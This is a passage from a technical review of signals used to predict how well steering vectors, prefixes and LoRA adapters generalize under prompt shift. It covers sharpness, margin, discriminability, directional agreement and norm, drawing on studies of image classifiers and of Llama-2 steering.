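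Local comparisons also protect against a misleading correlation over a mixed pool. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) describe an imaginary measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their classifiers it would reach a τ of 0.362, although it could not help anyone choose between networks of the same depth. They therefore vary one training setting at a time, compute τ within each small group of runs, and average the results, first over the groups and then over the settings. This average, written Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth measure. Pooling steering vectors for easy and hard behaviours creates the same problem as pooling networks of different depths.

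### Forty measures on thousands of classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures of generalization on 2,187 image classifiers. Most earlier papers that proposed a measure had tested it on only a handful of models. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 classifiers.

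They stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01. Otherwise some runs would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Even the small differences in training loss that remained around 0.01 had a Ψ of 0.147.

The table gives some of their results for ordinary test images. A positive number means a larger value of the measure goes with a larger gap, as theory predicts.

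| Measure | Learning rate varies | Depth varies | Dropout varies | Ψ over all seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with perturbations scaled to each weight | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound without that scaling | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.705 | 0.546 | −0.076 | 0.360 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.311 |
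| Inverse of the margin | 0.234 | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.121 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.174 | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.052 |
| Spectral bound (from each layer's largest singular value) | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.487 |

For comparison, the last row shows the score from predicting each network's true gap with a random error of about two percentage points. Scaled sharpness scored slightly better than that on average, and its correlation was positive in all seven settings. The spectral bound's correlation had the wrong sign in all seven. One could still use the bound by flipping its sign, but the theory behind it would no longer explain why it worked.

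Averaging can hide large differences between hyperparameters, as the dropout column shows. The unscaled sharpness bound has the third-highest Ψ in the table, counting the yardstick, but it tends to rank two networks in the wrong order when they differ only in dropout. Inverse margin has a small positive average because it does very well on depth and very badly on dropout, and the two partly cancel out.

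Jiang and colleagues also warn that a correlation may not be causal, since one setting can change both the measure and the generalization gap. Someone who only wants to pick a run can still use the correlation, as long as the new runs vary in the same ways as the old ones. The warning matters more for someone who trains adapters to have low sharpness in the hope of improving generalization.

### Failures that an average can hide

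A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that averaging is the wrong way to judge a theory of generalization. A theory that claims to explain the effect of changing depth or learning rate should do so across the whole range under study. Suppose a measure has a sign error of 0.05 in 18 comparisons and 1 in two others. Its average of 0.145 looks good, but the measure is wrong with every seed in those two comparisons.

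They therefore scored each measure by its worst local comparison. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one setting, such as a depth of two versus three, with ten seeds for each. They tested 24 measures, adapted from those of Jiang and colleagues, on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time.

Taking the worst of so many comparisons is a very severe test. A signal could fail it because of one odd configuration that nobody would use. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the failure as a reason to look more closely, and their breakdown by setting is more informative than the headline:

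- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds rose with more data in small, shallow networks while the actual error fell.
- When depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure did well on the step from three layers to four and failed completely on the step from four to five.
- When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.
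- Width was hard for every measure, partly because it made so little difference to the gap.

The finding on width also depends on a filter that Dziugaite and colleagues added. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. This keeps a signal from being penalized for failing to order runs that perform equally well. Jiang and colleagues had no such filter, and in their study even the noisy true gap scored only 0.360 when width varied.

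The two studies also reached different results about depth. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted its effect on generalization well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance on average for CIFAR-10. The second study used no dropout and a different range of settings, and it combined the two image datasets, which the first kept separate. Both studies used small convolutional networks and ordinary test images, so a fairly modest change in the training recipe changed which measures looked useful.

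### Choosing a classifier for corrupted images

Unlike those two studies, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of test data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, they tested classifiers on degraded versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences in which an image gradually changes. Both keep the original ten classes. The researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network (a simple three-layer one, a 32-layer residual network and Network in Network) and computed 40 measures from the original training data alone. They then evaluated the measures with all three scores.

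Some measures looked better on average rank correlation after the shift than before it. Input-gradient norm, which measures how fast the loss changes as the pixels change, had a Ψ of −0.03 with the ordinary generalization gap. Its Ψ with the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted images was 0.18 for corruptions and 0.22 for perturbations. Screening on ordinary test images would therefore have ruled this measure out. Calibration measures, which assess how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, also improved, but mainly in one architecture. Their average Ψ on corrupted images was 0.355 for Network in Network and below 0.1 for the other two architectures.

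Sign error depended heavily on which setting varied. For Network in Network on corrupted images, many measures were close to chance or worse when only the learning rate differed, while a broad set of measures was much more reliable when only weight decay differed. The poor results for learning rate are a serious weakness because it is one of the settings people tune most often.

To measure regret, Nakai and colleagues grouped the runs into 26 sets, each with one architecture, one hyperparameter sweep and one kind of shift. They used each signal to choose one run per set, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. The main analysis included only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. The 95% intervals are in brackets in the table.

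| Signal used to choose a run | Mean normalized regret, main analysis | Without the training-loss filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 (0.084–0.188) | 0.071 (0.038–0.114) |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 0.144 (0.060–0.253) |
| Sharpness | 0.144 (0.097–0.196) | 0.243 (0.150–0.343) |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 0.300 (0.210–0.398) |
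| Training loss, measured after training | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 0.292 (0.196–0.395) |
| Random choice | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 0.478 (0.424–0.530) |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 (0.302–0.573) | 0.370 (0.276–0.467) |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.556 (0.450–0.663) | 0.582 (0.484–0.674) |
| Norm of all weights | 0.581 (0.468–0.696) | 0.328 (0.205–0.463) |

In the main analysis, choosing runs by the best sharpness measure cut regret to about a third of what a random choice would give. Clean validation accuracy, the equivalent of held-out success for a learned intervention, did almost as well, and the intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking at the top of the table is uncertain. The two may still differ, since both were used to choose from the same sets and a paired comparison could reveal a smaller difference. Input-gradient norm ranks first by another score, the share of sets in which the chosen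 run was among the best fifth. Its share was 65%, against 58% for both scaled sharpness and validation accuracy.

Choosing the run with the smallest weights or the lowest PAC-Bayes bound gave more regret than choosing at random. Choosing by validation loss also gave more regret, though its interval includes the value for random choice. Validation accuracy and validation loss are computed on the same images but gave very different regret, which is another reason to include both in any comparison.

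The two scores can also disagree in the opposite direction from the example with four adapters. On corrupted images, scaled sharpness had an average Ψ of only 0.21, which corresponds to about 40% of local pairs in the wrong order if there are no ties, yet the runs selected with it were fairly good. This may be partly because the two scores group the runs differently, but a signal may also be poor at ordering middling runs and still be useful for avoiding bad ones.

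Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory because they did not fix the training-loss filter in advance. The filter removed about a quarter of the 12,975 runs. Without it, scaled sharpness looks like a far better predictor than validation accuracy, and their intervals no longer overlap.

The larger advantage may be less useful than it looks, because a network that has learned almost nothing can have a small gap. Such a network may also have a very flat loss, so choosing by sharpness could favour it. The filter nearly removes this problem. Each misclassified image contributes at least 0.69 to the loss, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 can misclassify at most about 1.4% of its training images. Among these runs, choosing the smallest gap is therefore almost the same as choosing the highest shifted accuracy. This makes the filtered figures the better guide for someone who wants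 an accurate model, even though the threshold was chosen late.

The results also varied between architectures. When Nakai and colleagues averaged the measures within each family, a different family did best for each of the three networks. For the residual network, the best family average was 0.307, not clearly better than the 0.364 for a random choice. The intervals in all these comparisons are calculated as if the sets were independent, but many share architectures, sweeps or trained runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

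The researchers limit their conclusions to these three networks and these artificial image changes. They do not extend the ranking of signals to natural shifts, changes of meaning, larger datasets, transformers or modern training recipes.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Perhaps a single measure does badly because generalization depends on two things at once. In June 2026, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested this with sixteen pairs of measures, combining four kinds of sharpness with four kinds of complexity, such as the norm of the weights. Earlier work had merged the two into one number with a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues kept them separate and made a prediction only when one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another. That network should then have the smaller gap. Their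 score, the Pareto contradiction rate, is the share of these predictions that turn out wrong:

contradiction rate = wrong predictions / all pairs in which one network is lower on both measures

The contradiction rate was often below 5% with suitable measures, but it depended heavily on the size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness. For a residual network without batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training), sharpness under tiny perturbations together with weight norm had a contradiction rate of 49.5%, about the same as guessing. With larger perturbations, the rate fell to 3.4%. In a vision transformer, where the complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images, larger perturbations reduced the rate from 40.6% to 9.4%.

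The choice of complexity measure mattered most when Cheng and colleagues pooled different kinds of network. In a pool of eight combinations of architecture and optimizer, large-perturbation sharpness had a contradiction rate of 27.0% when paired with weight norm and 6.6% when paired with output size. For one architecture, a wide residual network without batch normalization, none of the sixteen pairs had a rate below 27.7%. The researchers leave open whether this architecture needs better measurements or a third factor.

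These contradiction rates are much lower than the error rates implied by the earlier correlations. A Kendall correlation of 0.398, for example, means that about 30% of pairs are in the wrong order. But the contradiction rate leaves out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, and those are presumably the hard cases. Someone choosing among ten adapters could be left with three that the two measures can't rank, because in any pair of them the less sharp one is more complex.

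Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap as a difference in loss, whereas the earlier studies used classification error. Doubling a network's outputs leaves its accuracy unchanged but raises the test loss by increasing the loss on confident mistakes. This effect could explain some of the success of output size as a predictor. Cheng and colleagues used only ordinary test images, so their results don't show how the pairs would do after a shift.

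### One ranking for every shift

There is a simple argument that no training-time signal can work for every shift:

1. A training-time signal gives each intervention a number without using the shifted prompts. It therefore ranks the interventions in the same order whatever the shift turns out to be.
2. There are two interventions and two shifts such that one intervention does better under the first shift and the other does better under the second.
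3. The signal therefore fails to order those two interventions correctly under at least one of the shifts.

The first step follows from the definition of a training-time signal. It also covers any number of measures, as long as a rule fixed in advance combines them. The second step requires only that each of two adapters succeeds on some prompts where the other fails. Someone can then collect the first adapter's successes into one test set and the second's into another, and the ranking will reverse between the two sets.

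How much this matters depends on how many pairs reverse. If a share q of pairs changes order between two shifts, every fixed signal misorders each of those pairs under one of them, so its Kendall correlation averaged over the two shifts cannot exceed 1 − q. With 10% of pairs reversing, the ceiling is 0.9, far above the 0.516 that scaled sharpness averaged in the study by Jiang and colleagues. With 80% reversing, the ceiling is 0.2, so even a perfect theory of generalization would help little.

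When only the learning rate varied in Nakai and colleagues' residual network, sharpness had a correlation of 0.60 with the ordinary generalization gap and −0.52 with the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. Part of this reversal comes from how the two quantities are defined. The gap subtracts clean test accuracy and the drop starts from it, so a network with high clean accuracy tends to have a small gap and a large drop. Boglioni and colleagues provide better evidence. They sometimes found negative partial correlations between language models' results on different shifted tests, which suggests that some reversals do happen.

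Defenders of a single signal can reply that it only has to work for the shifts that people actually meet. A new system message or a new subject is a realistic shift, but a test set assembled from one adapter's failures is not, and the same qualities may help on many realistic shifts. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly think that a useful theory of generalization must have limited scope. When Nakai and colleagues compared five severities of image corruption separately, plain sharpness had a regret between 0.05 and 0.14 at every level. The regret of sharpness scaled by the size of the weights varied much more, from 0.11 to 0.44. These figures are rough because there were only four to ten sets at each level, but they suggest that one fixed signal can do well across a family of related shifts.

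Both sides can therefore be right, depending on how often interventions for the same behaviour change rank between realistic shifts. Researchers could measure this before scoring any signal, by testing one set of adapters on several kinds of shifted prompts and comparing the rankings. If the rankings mostly agree, a good signal is possible; otherwise, a forecast will need some information about the shift. Nakai and colleagues tried a version of this by using labelled results from one kind of image shift to decide which measure to trust on the other kind. This beat a random choice but did no better than a choice based on clean data.

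### From classifiers to learned interventions

The scoring methods carry over to learned interventions almost unchanged. A candidate set could be twenty adapters for one behaviour, tested under one kind of shift. Local comparisons would vary the learning rate, the LoRA rank, the prefix length or a steering vector's layer, one at a time. Held-out success and random choice would be the baselines, and the runs would need similar training losses for a fair comparison. Most importantly, behaviour would replace depth in Jiang and colleagues' imaginary example.

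Noise is a bigger problem with a small set of prompts than with CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on 200 shifted prompts. Many adapters for one behaviour will probably differ by less than 2.8 points. Dziugaite and colleagues filtered out pairs whose differences could be noise, and a study that does not will mostly be scoring signals on whether they predict chance differences.

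The ranking of the signals is much less likely to carry over. All four studies trained whole networks from scratch, and none tested a steering vector, a prefix or an adapter. Much of the variation in the first two came from depth, width or the amount of training data. In a set of interventions on one frozen model, depth and width are constant, and the training data often are too. The learning rate still varies, and it is the setting on which many measures failed when the images were corrupted. The sign-error tests also compared different configurations, so they do not show whether a signal can be used to choose among five adapters that differ only in their random seed.

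The shifts also differ in kind. Noise changes a photograph only slightly, which may be why input-gradient norm was useful there, while rewriting a question or changing its subject alters the input much more. A blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog, but a new system message can change the frozen model's own preference, and Tan and colleagues linked such changes to worse transfer. Because the change comes from the model and the new prompt, two adapters with the same sharpness, margin and norm could operate under very different conditions once the prompt changes.

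## Margin, separation and agreement among training examples

If two steering vectors both produce the wanted answer on every training question, it seems reasonable to trust the one that does so by a wider margin more on new prompts. Similar reasoning favours a vector whose wanted and unwanted answers lie far apart inside the model, or whose training examples all point the same way. These signals take almost no compute, but the evidence for them is mostly about which behaviours can be steered at all, and much less about which of several vectors to use.

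### Output margin and the multiplier

The output margin of a training example is the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of its best rival:

m = z(wanted answer) − max z(any other answer)

A two-option question has only one competing answer, so the margin equals the preference that Tan and colleagues use to calculate steerability. For a prefix or an adapter that produces longer text, one can calculate the margin at each token of the reference answer and then take the average or the minimum.

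The argument for large margins is that they tolerate larger changes in the logits. If a shift changes every logit by less than half the margin, the wanted answer stays ahead. With a margin of 4, for example, it stays ahead if each logit changes by less than 2.

But anyone can enlarge the margin by turning up the multiplier. Over the range where the preference rises in a straight line,

m(λ) ≈ m(0) + λs

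where s is the slope for that question. A question with an unsteered margin of −1 and a slope of 1.5 has a margin of 0.5 at a multiplier of 1, and 5 at a multiplier of 4. The direction of the vector is the same in both cases, so the larger margin contains no new information about the behaviour.

A larger multiplier also magnifies the vector's effect on shifted prompts. Suppose vector P has a slope of 2 on the training questions and 1.5 on shifted ones, while vector Q has slopes of 1 and −0.5. If all the unsteered margins are zero, P at a multiplier of 1 has a training margin of 2, and Q at a multiplier of 3 has a training margin of 3. Choosing by training margin would select Q, even though Q lowers the preference on shifted prompts by 1.5 and P raises it by 1.5. Large multipliers also push the model further from the wanted answer on anti-steerable questions, and Panickssery and colleagues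 found that they reduce the quality of the model's writing.

An adapter has a similar adjustable scale, the constant α/r. For prefixes and adapters, longer training also tends to raise the margin, because the usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If training considers only the two options, the loss on a question with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.13 for a margin of 2 and 0.007 for a margin of 5. The margin and the training loss on that question then give the same information on different scales.

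Dividing the gain in margin by the length of the added vector, (m(λ) − m(0)) / (λ‖v‖), removes the effect of the multiplier. Within the straight-line range, the result is the slope of the margin on the training questions for a vector of length 1. This signal is fairer, but it is close to what a held-out steerability test would measure. In Jiang and colleagues' study of image classifiers, the inverse margin was a weak predictor. No study appears to have ranked finished steering vectors, prefixes or adapters by output margin and then checked the ranking on shifted prompts.

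### Separation and agreement inside the model

The discriminability index and directional agreement use activations instead of answers. Each training pair gives two activations at the chosen layer, a₊ for the wanted answer and a₋ for its opposite.

The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. The first step is to reduce each activation to its position along v:

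p = a·v / ‖v‖

The index is then

d′ = |mean(p₊) − mean(p₋)| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the two groups' positions. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Directional agreement compares each pair's difference, δᵢ = a₊ − a₋, with the steering vector:

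agreement = (1/N) Σ δᵢ·v / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

This is the average cosine between the differences and v, and it equals 1 when all the differences point exactly the same way.

For example, the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1. Their mean, (0.9, 0.3), has a cosine of 0.95 with each, so it points in nearly the same direction as both. If the second difference is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the mean is (0.2, 0.4) and both cosines fall to 0.45, so the mean matches neither direction well.

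| Signal | What it measures | Effect of matching the answers into different pairs | Effect of doubling the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output margin | Logits of the steered model | None | Changes it |
| d′ | Positions of the activations along v | None | None |
| Directional agreement | Differences within pairs | Changes it | None |

One of agreement and d′ can be high while the other is low. Suppose three wanted answers lie at 11, 1 and −9 along v, and their unwanted partners at 10, 0 and −10. Every difference is +1, so agreement is perfect, but d′ is only 0.12 because positions along v vary far more between questions than between the two answers to each question. Conversely, suppose two pairs have the same unwanted activation and their differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The wanted and unwanted groups do not overlap along the mean difference, (1, 0), yet agreement is only 0.32.

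Agreement also depends on the number of pairs, since every difference contributes to the mean. If all the differences have length 1 and c is the average cosine between two different ones, then

agreement² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)c

When the differences are unrelated (c = 0), agreement is 0.06 with 250 pairs but 0.32 with ten, which could be mistaken for a real signal. A comparison between datasets should therefore either use the same number of pairs from each or build v from half of the pairs and measure agreement on the other half.

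### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun and colleagues tested both activation signals on 36 of the model-written multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, they built an averaged vector from 250 training pairs at layer 13. They then added it at a multiplier of 1 and measured the change in preference on 500 other questions from the same dataset.

Agreement was highest for the behaviours that steered best. It averaged 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and fell to 0.42, 0.34, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.19 in successive groups of six. Across all 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with steerability and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable questions. With so few datasets, the 0.76 is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

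The discriminability index had a rank correlation of 0.71 with agreement, and Braun and colleagues report that it also predicts larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. The questions about accepting a new, neutral goal steer well, and their two answers form tight, separate clusters along v. On the questions about average utilitarianism, the view that average well-being is what matters, both groups spread far from their means and overlap.

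Even the best of these agreement scores are fairly low. If the differences in a dataset have similar lengths, an agreement of 0.48 implies an average cosine of only about 0.23 between the differences from two pairs. An agreement of 0.19 implies about 0.03, meaning the differences are nearly perpendicular on average. Averaging still produces a useful vector in the better datasets because the part the differences share remains while much of the rest cancels.

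In a thesis that extends this work, Braun also measured how quickly the vector settles as the number of training pairs grows, using a vector built from 500 pairs as the reference. For most datasets, cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The vectors for more steerable behaviours generally settled faster.

This is largely the finding about agreement in another form. With n pairs whose differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of c, the expected cosine between the resulting vector and the one from unlimited data is approximately

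√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

Ten pairs should therefore give a cosine of about 0.87 when c is 0.23, but only 0.49 when c is 0.03. Fast convergence also does not guarantee good steering. In tests with small subsets, the datasets ranked 29th and 32nd for steerability had average cosines of 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as the top five.

The steerable datasets also tended to have longer activation differences, with more variation in length. When Braun divided the lengths by each dataset's average, the distributions looked much the same for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. Braun calls the lengths "not predictive" in the slides for the thesis defence. The pattern in raw length is therefore weaker evidence than the correlations for agreement. Disagreement also shortens the vector itself, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

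d′ needs to be measured along the vector that will be added to the model. Braun also tried linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. Along that direction, the groups did not overlap even for a dataset that steered badly, and d′ did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering vector. Perfect separation means little here, because a plane can almost always split 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions into any two groups. The fact that a classifier can tell the answers apart therefore does not show that adding the average difference between them will change the model's behaviour.

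### From held-out questions to a changed instruction

All of these correlations come from held-out prompts, and they compare behaviours. They can still support a limited inference about shifted prompts. Tan and colleagues used the same model and layer and largely the same datasets, and their correlation between held-out and shifted steerability was 0.891. When one quantity has correlations r₁ and r₂ with two others, the correlation between those two must lie in the range

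r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With 0.76 and 0.891, the range is 0.38 to 0.97. If the datasets and measures matched exactly, agreement would have to be at least a moderate predictor of which behaviours still respond under the new instruction. But they match only approximately, and the conclusion also depends on the high correlation in Llama. Braun and colleagues did not test Qwen, but if the same 0.76 held there, Qwen's lower correlation of 0.694 would give a range of 0.06 to nearly 1.

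A developer with 500 held-out questions can measure steerability directly, and the calculation does not show that agreement adds anything to that test. Agreement would be most useful to someone with training pairs but no held-out questions, or as a warning before any steering.

The results are also hard to use for choosing between averaged vectors for one behaviour. Braun and colleagues report that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 pairs have cosines above 0.99, so they point in nearly the same direction. Vectors from only 5 to 30 pairs vary widely, but the study did not test whether samples with higher agreement produced better vectors.

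Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and every test question was multiple-choice. Braun and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other methods that add a constant vector, including optimized ones, but are less sure about methods that transform the activations with a matrix. They also stress that the findings are correlations. One plausible explanation is that a consistent internal direction for a behaviour causes both high agreement and good steerability. If so, changing the training pairs to raise their agreement might not improve the vector.

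### When every pair shares the wrong feature

Agreement measures how consistent the training differences are, whatever makes them consistent. Suppose the wanted answer to every training question is Yes. Each difference then combines the behaviour itself with the contrast between saying Yes and saying No. If every difference is (1, 3), where the first number is the behaviour and the second is the Yes contrast, the steering vector is also (1, 3) and agreement is perfect.

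Suppose the first number always adds 1 to the preference for the wanted answer, while the second adds 3 when that answer is Yes and subtracts 3 when it is No. The wanted answer is Yes on the training questions and on held-out questions from the same source, so the vector changes the preference by 1 + 3 = 4. If someone rewords the questions so that the wanted answer is No, the vector changes the preference by 1 − 3 = −2.

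If the training data is balanced so that half of the wanted answers are No, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the steering vector is (1, 0). This vector raises the preference by 1 under both wordings, although its agreement is only 0.32.

| Training data | Vector | Agreement | Effect when Yes is wanted | Effect when No is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted answer always Yes | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 4 | −2 |
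| Half Yes, half No | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who chose the vector with the higher agreement would get the one that fails after the rewording. The discriminability index would not help detect this, because without other variation both datasets separate perfectly along their own vectors. Success on held-out questions from the unbalanced source would also be misleading. Detecting the weakness would require the balanced data or some knowledge of how the prompts might change.

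In practice, steering vectors pick up features of the prompts around them. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a separate network to generate steering vectors from descriptions of what the model should do. In the version that also takes in the user's prompt, even vectors for different concepts resemble each other, which the paper attributes to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance is much weaker in the version that uses only the description. Training pairs from one template could therefore agree with each other partly because of the template.

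### Seven kinds of training prompt

Braun and colleagues' comparison of training prompts comes close to testing this problem. The standard training prompt is a question with one of the two answers filled in. The other types add an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, and some leave out the answer. When the answer is left out, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction or the examples.

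Braun's thesis shows that these additions raised agreement among the training differences. The vectors also settled much faster. With small subsets of pairs that had an instruction but no filled-in answer, the average cosine to the reference vector was between 0.96 and 1.00 on all 36 datasets. With the standard pairs, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.91. One likely reason is that every pair in a dataset has the same two instructions, so the contrast in their wording is part of every difference.

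Braun and colleagues then tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, without instructions or worked examples. These questions count as a mild shift from the training prompts for vectors trained on the more elaborate prompts. The table gives their results, with the change in preference measured in logits.

| Training prompts | Mean change, all 36 datasets | Anti-steerable, all 36 | Mean change, six most steerable | Anti-steerable, same six |
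|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filled in (standard) | 1.30 | 33.2% | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 2.12 | 9.5% |
| Five examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 2.34 | 11.7% |
| Answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 2.71 | 16.8% |
| Answer and examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 2.59 | 22.5% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 3.15 | 10.3% |
| Answer, instruction and examples | 0.58 | 42.8% | 2.55 | 22.3% |

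Over all 36 datasets, the standard prompts had the lowest agreement and the largest average effect. Two of the prompt types with higher agreement had somewhat fewer anti-steerable questions than the standard prompts, but three had clearly more. Agreement therefore predicts steerability fairly well across behaviours but is a poor guide for choosing a training prompt for a given behaviour.

The comparison may favour the standard vectors because, as Braun acknowledges, the test format resembles the standard training format. Each vector also keeps the length that averaging gave it, so a smaller effect could partly reflect a shorter vector.

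The three prompt types that combine a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples or both produce fairly similar vectors, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors from prompts with and without a filled-in answer differ partly because the model processes text differently when it is about to answer than when it has just answered. For many pairs of prompt types, the effects correlate above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions are much more mixed, and some are negative. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore help with different questions. Neither agreement nor d′ averaged over the training set would reveal this.

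### Newer models and optimized vectors

*Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, found that d′ reliably identifies the best layer for steering Gemma-2-9B-IT, a newer model than Llama-2, on five multiple-choice datasets. When d′ is high, it also helps predict whether steering will succeed on a single example. Each layer gives a different vector for the same behaviour, so the layer result is more direct evidence than a comparison of behaviours that d′ can help someone choose a vector. However, the paper does not address shifted prompts, and *Where to Steer* found that steering at one fixed layer could have a negative overall effect when the instructions changed.

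Nguyen and colleagues did change the prompts, but they measured agreement between finished vectors from different settings. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors built from different cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, compared with within about 0.02 of zero for random directions. This is consistent with their successful transfer between cues. But the vector from the BBH questions, taken from an early layer, worked on the other question sets without being aligned with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately aligned, although steering had little effect. Similar directions were thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful effect. Comparing vectors also requires one from the new setting, so it cannot provide a training-time signal for unseen prompts.

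Agreement among training examples is harder to define for vectors trained by gradient descent, because they need not involve the activation differences that an averaged vector is made from. One option is to measure agreement among the gradients of the individual examples, which show how each example would change the vector. Before training, when v is zero, this agreement is a property of the data and is the same for every random seed. At the end of successful training, the average gradient is close to zero and has no meaningful direction to compare the individual gradients with.

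Another option is to collect activation differences anyway and measure their cosine with each finished vector. This gives different runs different scores, but it may give a good vector a low score, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that very different directions can have the same effect on behaviour. An optimized vector could contain a large component that has no effect on later layers, which would lower its cosine with every difference without making it less effective.

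Optimized vectors can generalize. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* trained them directly on the same kinds of task as its adapters, and they worked on questions of a different kind from the training examples. It added the vector only at the last token before the response in the tasks about risky and safe choices, and only at the code names in the tasks about unnamed functions and places. No published study seems to have ranked several optimized vectors for one behaviour by d′ or agreement and then tested them on shifted prompts.

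Prefixes and adapters allow a similar measurement. For each training prompt, one can subtract the frozen model's activation at a given layer from the activation with the intervention, then measure how well these changes agree across prompts. High agreement would mean that the prefix or adapter acts much like a constant steering vector at that layer. It is unclear whether this predicts success on unseen prompts, because when *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* replaced an adapter with the single direction extracted from it, the direction generalized worse than the adapter.

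## Norm: the size of the intervention

The size of an intervention is one of the easiest signals to compute, since most measures of it need only the learned numbers. In theory, a smaller change should be safer because it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Results from adapters partly support this. But a longer averaged steering vector can indicate better training data, and the length of an optimized vector may reflect the training settings more than how well the vector works.

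The norm of all the weights was a poor predictor of generalization in image classifiers, but those were whole networks trained from scratch. For an intervention on a frozen model, the relevant norm is the size of the change.

### Measures of size

The length of a steering vector v is ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … ). If the multiplier is λ, the vector added to the model's activations has length |λ|‖v‖.

The usual norms of a weight change ΔW are computed from its singular values. A matrix acts as a set of separate channels, each of which scales one input direction by a singular value sᵢ and maps it to one output direction. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight channels in each matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, Σsᵢ. The Frobenius norm is √(Σsᵢ²), which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the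 largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input.

| Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

These invented changes show that the choice of norm can alter the ranking. The first and third have the same Frobenius norm, but the third has twice the nuclear norm and half the spectral norm.

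For a LoRA adapter, the norm should be computed on the full product, (α/r)BA, because doubling B and halving A changes the norms of both factors without changing the adapter's behaviour.

Distance from the starting point is the length of the difference between the final and initial values. BA starts at zero, so for an adapter this distance is the norm of BA. A soft prompt may start from the embeddings of real words, so its vectors can be long even if training barely changed them. Length is also a poor guide to a soft prompt's effect because most current models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them.

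### Why small changes should transfer

A weight change with spectral norm s alters a layer's output by at most s‖x‖ for any input x, including one from an unseen prompt. PAC-Bayes bounds also use norms to measure the distance between the learned solution and one fixed in advance.

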